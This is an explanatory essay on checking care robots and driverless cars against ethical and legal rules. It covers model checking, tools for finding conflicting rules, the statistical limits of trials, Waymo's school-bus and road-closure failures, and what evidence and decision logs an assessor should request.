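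In the laboratory, the robot misjudged how long its movements would take and reached the "person" from the side instead of blocking the way ahead. It still prevented the accident because it kept replanning, but the proof did not guarantee that it would. The proof also does not settle what counts as danger. The researchers set the danger distance at 1.5 metres in most of their experiments and 1 metre in the last. Changing this distance can alter what the robot does without affecting the proof.

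### How quickly the states multiply

The NAO robot's decision module had 1,192 states when there were two tasks to choose from, and each check took less than a minute. Bremner and colleagues also tried to check the module with three tasks, but gave up after a week.

One extra task makes such a difference because the module compares tasks in pairs. Under each of the three laws, either task in a pair can be better, or neither, so each pair has 3³ = 27 possible results. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations, and four tasks form six pairs, which gives more than 387 million. Other facts, such as walking distances, multiply these numbers further.

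The researchers finished the three-task check only after ruling out circular preferences, in which task A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model then had 1,708,076 states, and checking each of the three laws took 64 to 76 hours. Without the restriction, the checker quickly found a case in which the robot chose no task because none was best. The assumption is reasonable here because distances cannot be circular in this way. For less certain assumptions, the researchers suggest a monitor that watches the robot at work and reacts when one of them fails.

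A nursing home with 40 bedrooms like the one in the table would have 4⁴⁰ states, or about 10²⁴. If the rooms don't affect each other, an engineer can check one room and apply the result to all of them. But a robot that serves the whole home can be in only one room at a time, so a request in room 12 may make it late to close the curtains in room 4. The engineer could make the rooms independent again by giving each one its own curtain motor and controller. An exhaustive check is often possible only if engineers restrict what a robot does and what can interfere with it.

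*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers full verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of this growth and partly because some of their components are not symbolic. A checker can also only look for violations of requirements that someone has written, and *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that writing them is difficult. Engineers are used to writing requirements for narrow settings, and it is very hard to turn what people find obviously reasonable into a precise requirement.

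### Checking rules against each other

Rules can contain faults before any robot follows them. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLEECVAL, a tool that translates SLEEC rules into a formal language with a clock and runs a model checker on them. It finds conflicting and redundant rules and gives a counterexample for each problem. Because it compares rules in pairs, it can miss faults that appear only when three or more rules interact.

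Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check the whole set at once. Their software turns each possible fault into a question about whether some sequence of events exists, and a solver searches for one:

| Fault | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Can this situation arise without the robot eventually having to break a rule? | No |
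| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while keeping all the others? | No |
| Excessive restriction | Can the robot do this desirable thing while keeping every rule? | No |
| Insufficiency | Can this harm happen while the robot keeps every rule? | Yes |

One of their example rules requires a robot to start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. The exception only removes the duty to start, so although this looks like a privacy rule, nothing forbids the robot to dress the patient in front of the open window. If someone lists that as a harm, the solver will find a sequence of events in which it happens and no rule is broken. The first two questions can be answered from the rules alone, but the last two also depend on people thinking of the right goals and harms.

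Feng and colleagues tried the software on 233 rules from nine case studies and found 62 issues. When the solver finds a conflict, it can identify the rules responsible, so a lawyer or carer can fix them without reading a proof.

Kolyakov and colleagues distinguish conflicts that arise whenever a rule applies from those that arise only in some situations. A short trial will probably expose the first kind, but the second may stay hidden for months. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example from patient monitoring, where the rules work until a patient changes their consent while the system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. The new consent forbids the tracking, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller has no acceptable next step.

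Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check a robot's design against them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot that must call for help within four minutes of finding its user on the floor. In one candidate design, the robot finished its current task before dealing with emergencies. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, abandoned the errand after three minutes, obtained the user's assent two minutes later and then called for help, a minute too late. The rule was sound, and the robot would have obeyed it if it had not been on an errand when the user fell.

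### Consistent rules that are wrong

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a set of rules that worked exactly as written but would still have left people in a burning house. The rules were for a smart home that follows the principle of double effect, which permits an action with both good and bad consequences only under certain conditions. One condition is that the bad consequence must not be the means to the good one.

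The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. If a fire broke out at night, the home had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. But the principle forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one, and having the lights on counted as bad, so the home did not evacuate the people.

The overall balance was +9, and most people who read the list of values would have approved it. Nobody needs the lights by day, so a daytime fire drill would not have exposed this fault. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough, and they recommend also checking important scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. Even after finding the fault, the designers could not agree on how to repair the model. Dennis and Fisher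 now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of having the lights on, rather than as a means to the evacuation.

The same scenario checks can help when a robot learns its norms, provided it stores them as explicit rules. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a robot could repeat the checks whenever it learns something and warn people if a new preference contradicts ordinary ethics. They think formal verification of purely learned systems may not currently be feasible, which would leave testing as the way to check them.

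### What trials can show

Suppose a home stages 300 trials in which an undressed actor asks a learned robot to open the curtains, and the robot never does. If its true rate of violations were *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a violation would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

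| Trials without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If each of 40 residents makes such a request once a week, the robot will receive 2,080 of them a year. A rate of 1% would mean about 21 exposures a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 about one every five years. A home might accept the second figure, but testing for it would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per trial. A single violation in 300 trials would also raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

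The trials have to be independent. Thirty trials in each of the home's ten bedrooms make 300 trials, but if the robot fails whenever a mirror faces the bed, repeating the trial in a room without a mirror adds no information about that fault. For faults that depend on the room, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of rooms with such a fault is 26%.

The limits also apply only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the robot never fails in good light but exposes the resident in 10% of cases in dim light. If 1% of the trials take place in dim light, the overall rate in the test is 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that 300 trials will produce no violations. In winter, when 30% of requests come in dim light, the rate will be 3%, three times the upper limit calculated from the test. More trials under the same conditions would tighten the limit but would not make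 it apply to winter. A new version of the model also needs new trials, because it may behave differently from the old one.

Wording is one of the conditions that change. Chang and colleagues found that reminders in the prompt made the models they tested somewhat less harmful, and in *NormAct* reminders helped the planners keep more norms. But the reminders also gave the models a hint, so these results probably overstate the effect of rewording alone. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which did not involve robots, reversing the order of the options changed some of a model's moral verdicts.

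None of these studies shows how often a robot would change its action if a resident asked for "some light in here" instead of asking it to open the curtains. A home can measure this by keeping the scene fixed and varying only the request. It should also repeat each wording several times, because a model that sometimes answers the same words differently could be mistaken for one that is sensitive to phrasing. The instructions that staff write for the robot need the same tests, and any edit to them, however small, is a reason to test again.

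A logic-based robot needs trials too, to test its cameras and language model. If it has an action filter, engineers can concentrate on whether the filter receives accurate information, because they have a proof of what it does with that information. Without a filter, they have to test the whole chain from request to movement.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Driverless cars already work under explicit rules on a far larger scale than any care robot, and the rule to stop for a school bus is very explicit. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating the company Waymo after one of its cars drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, some of them after the company had updated its software. In December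 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

A second set of failures involved road closures. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of November it had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

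Yet Waymo's cars seem to hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

These findings are compatible, because a crash rate covers all driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a very small part of it. Passing a bus also rarely injures anyone, so even frequent violations would hardly affect the crash figures. With more than half a million rides a week, a fault that affects one ride in 100,000 would still occur about five times a week. To compare Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers on this norm, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass the same buses illegally.

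It is tempting to treat the cases as evidence against either learned models or written rules, but the outward behaviour doesn't identify the cause. A car might pass a bus for any of these reasons:

- Its sensors never had a view of the flashing lights or the stop arm.
- It had a clear view but classified the bus wrongly.
- It recognised the bus, but a rule let it continue after a brief stop.
- It had the right rule, but a learned planner gave it too little weight.

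Waymo said that in the Atlanta case the bus was partly blocking a driveway that the Waymo car was leaving, and that the lights and stop arm were out of the car's view. That would put the failure in the first group, though a human driver might have stopped anyway on seeing a school bus at that angle. The company's account does not explain the Austin cases. On the freeway, a car would try to go round the patrol cars if it took them for ordinary obstacles, and might also do so if it recognised a police block but had no rule about it. The ban and the recalls show that the cars broke the norms, but identifying which component failed would require internal records.

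### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor deciding whether to approve a robot for a nursing home should begin with the supplier's list of rules, including their rankings, exceptions and definitions of terms such as "dressed". The supplier should also provide the results of any formal checks and the assumptions behind them. The assessor can check whether those assumptions hold in the building, for example whether the robot can reach every window within a minute. If the supplier has no list because the model learned its norms only through training, the assessor can still write one and use it to design the trials.

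The assessor also needs the error rates of the component that recognises the facts. A single accuracy figure is of little use, because mistaking an undressed resident for a dressed one does far more harm than the reverse. The supplier should report a separate rate for each of these errors, in both daylight and dim light, and for hospital gowns and towels as well as ordinary clothes. It should also report how often two sensors fail together, since a second camera adds little protection if the same shadow causes both to fail.

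Assessors also need to test what the robot does when facts are missing. The curtain rule that Troquard and colleagues translated depends on three readings: whether the user has asked, is dressed and is highly distressed. Each can be true, false or unknown, which gives 27 cases. All three readings are known in eight of these, and at least one is missing in the other 19. An assessor can ask what the robot does in each of the 19, then cover a camera to check the answer. Old readings can be as misleading as missing ones. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a robot updates its sensor readings many times a second, whereas consent may need renewing only after days or weeks. The robot therefore needs a stated limit on how long it may rely on each kind of fact.

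The robot should keep logs that let someone else reconstruct its decisions. Bremner and colleagues built a recorder for their NAO, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. About once a second, it recorded the time, the positions of the robot and the "person", the options under consideration, the score of each option, the robot's beliefs, the rules it applied and the plan it chose. Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose storing a source and a level of confidence with each fact, which would let an investigator distinguish an uncertain camera reading from an entry in the home's records.

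A learned planner does not apply explicit rules that could be recorded, so its log should contain the images, the full text of its instructions, the version of the model and any random settings. An investigator can then rerun a decision, changing one input at a time to see which inputs affected it. The assessor can test this before approving the robot by choosing a few decisions from a trial and asking an engineer who was not present to work out the reason for each from the log alone, such as why the curtains opened.

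The home also needs a right to read the logs, which it should settle in the contract before an incident occurs. Bremner and colleagues observe that companies whose vehicles carry such recorders have so far let only their own experts examine the data. If a supplier does the same, a resident's daughter who wants to know why the curtains were open will have to rely on the company that built the robot.
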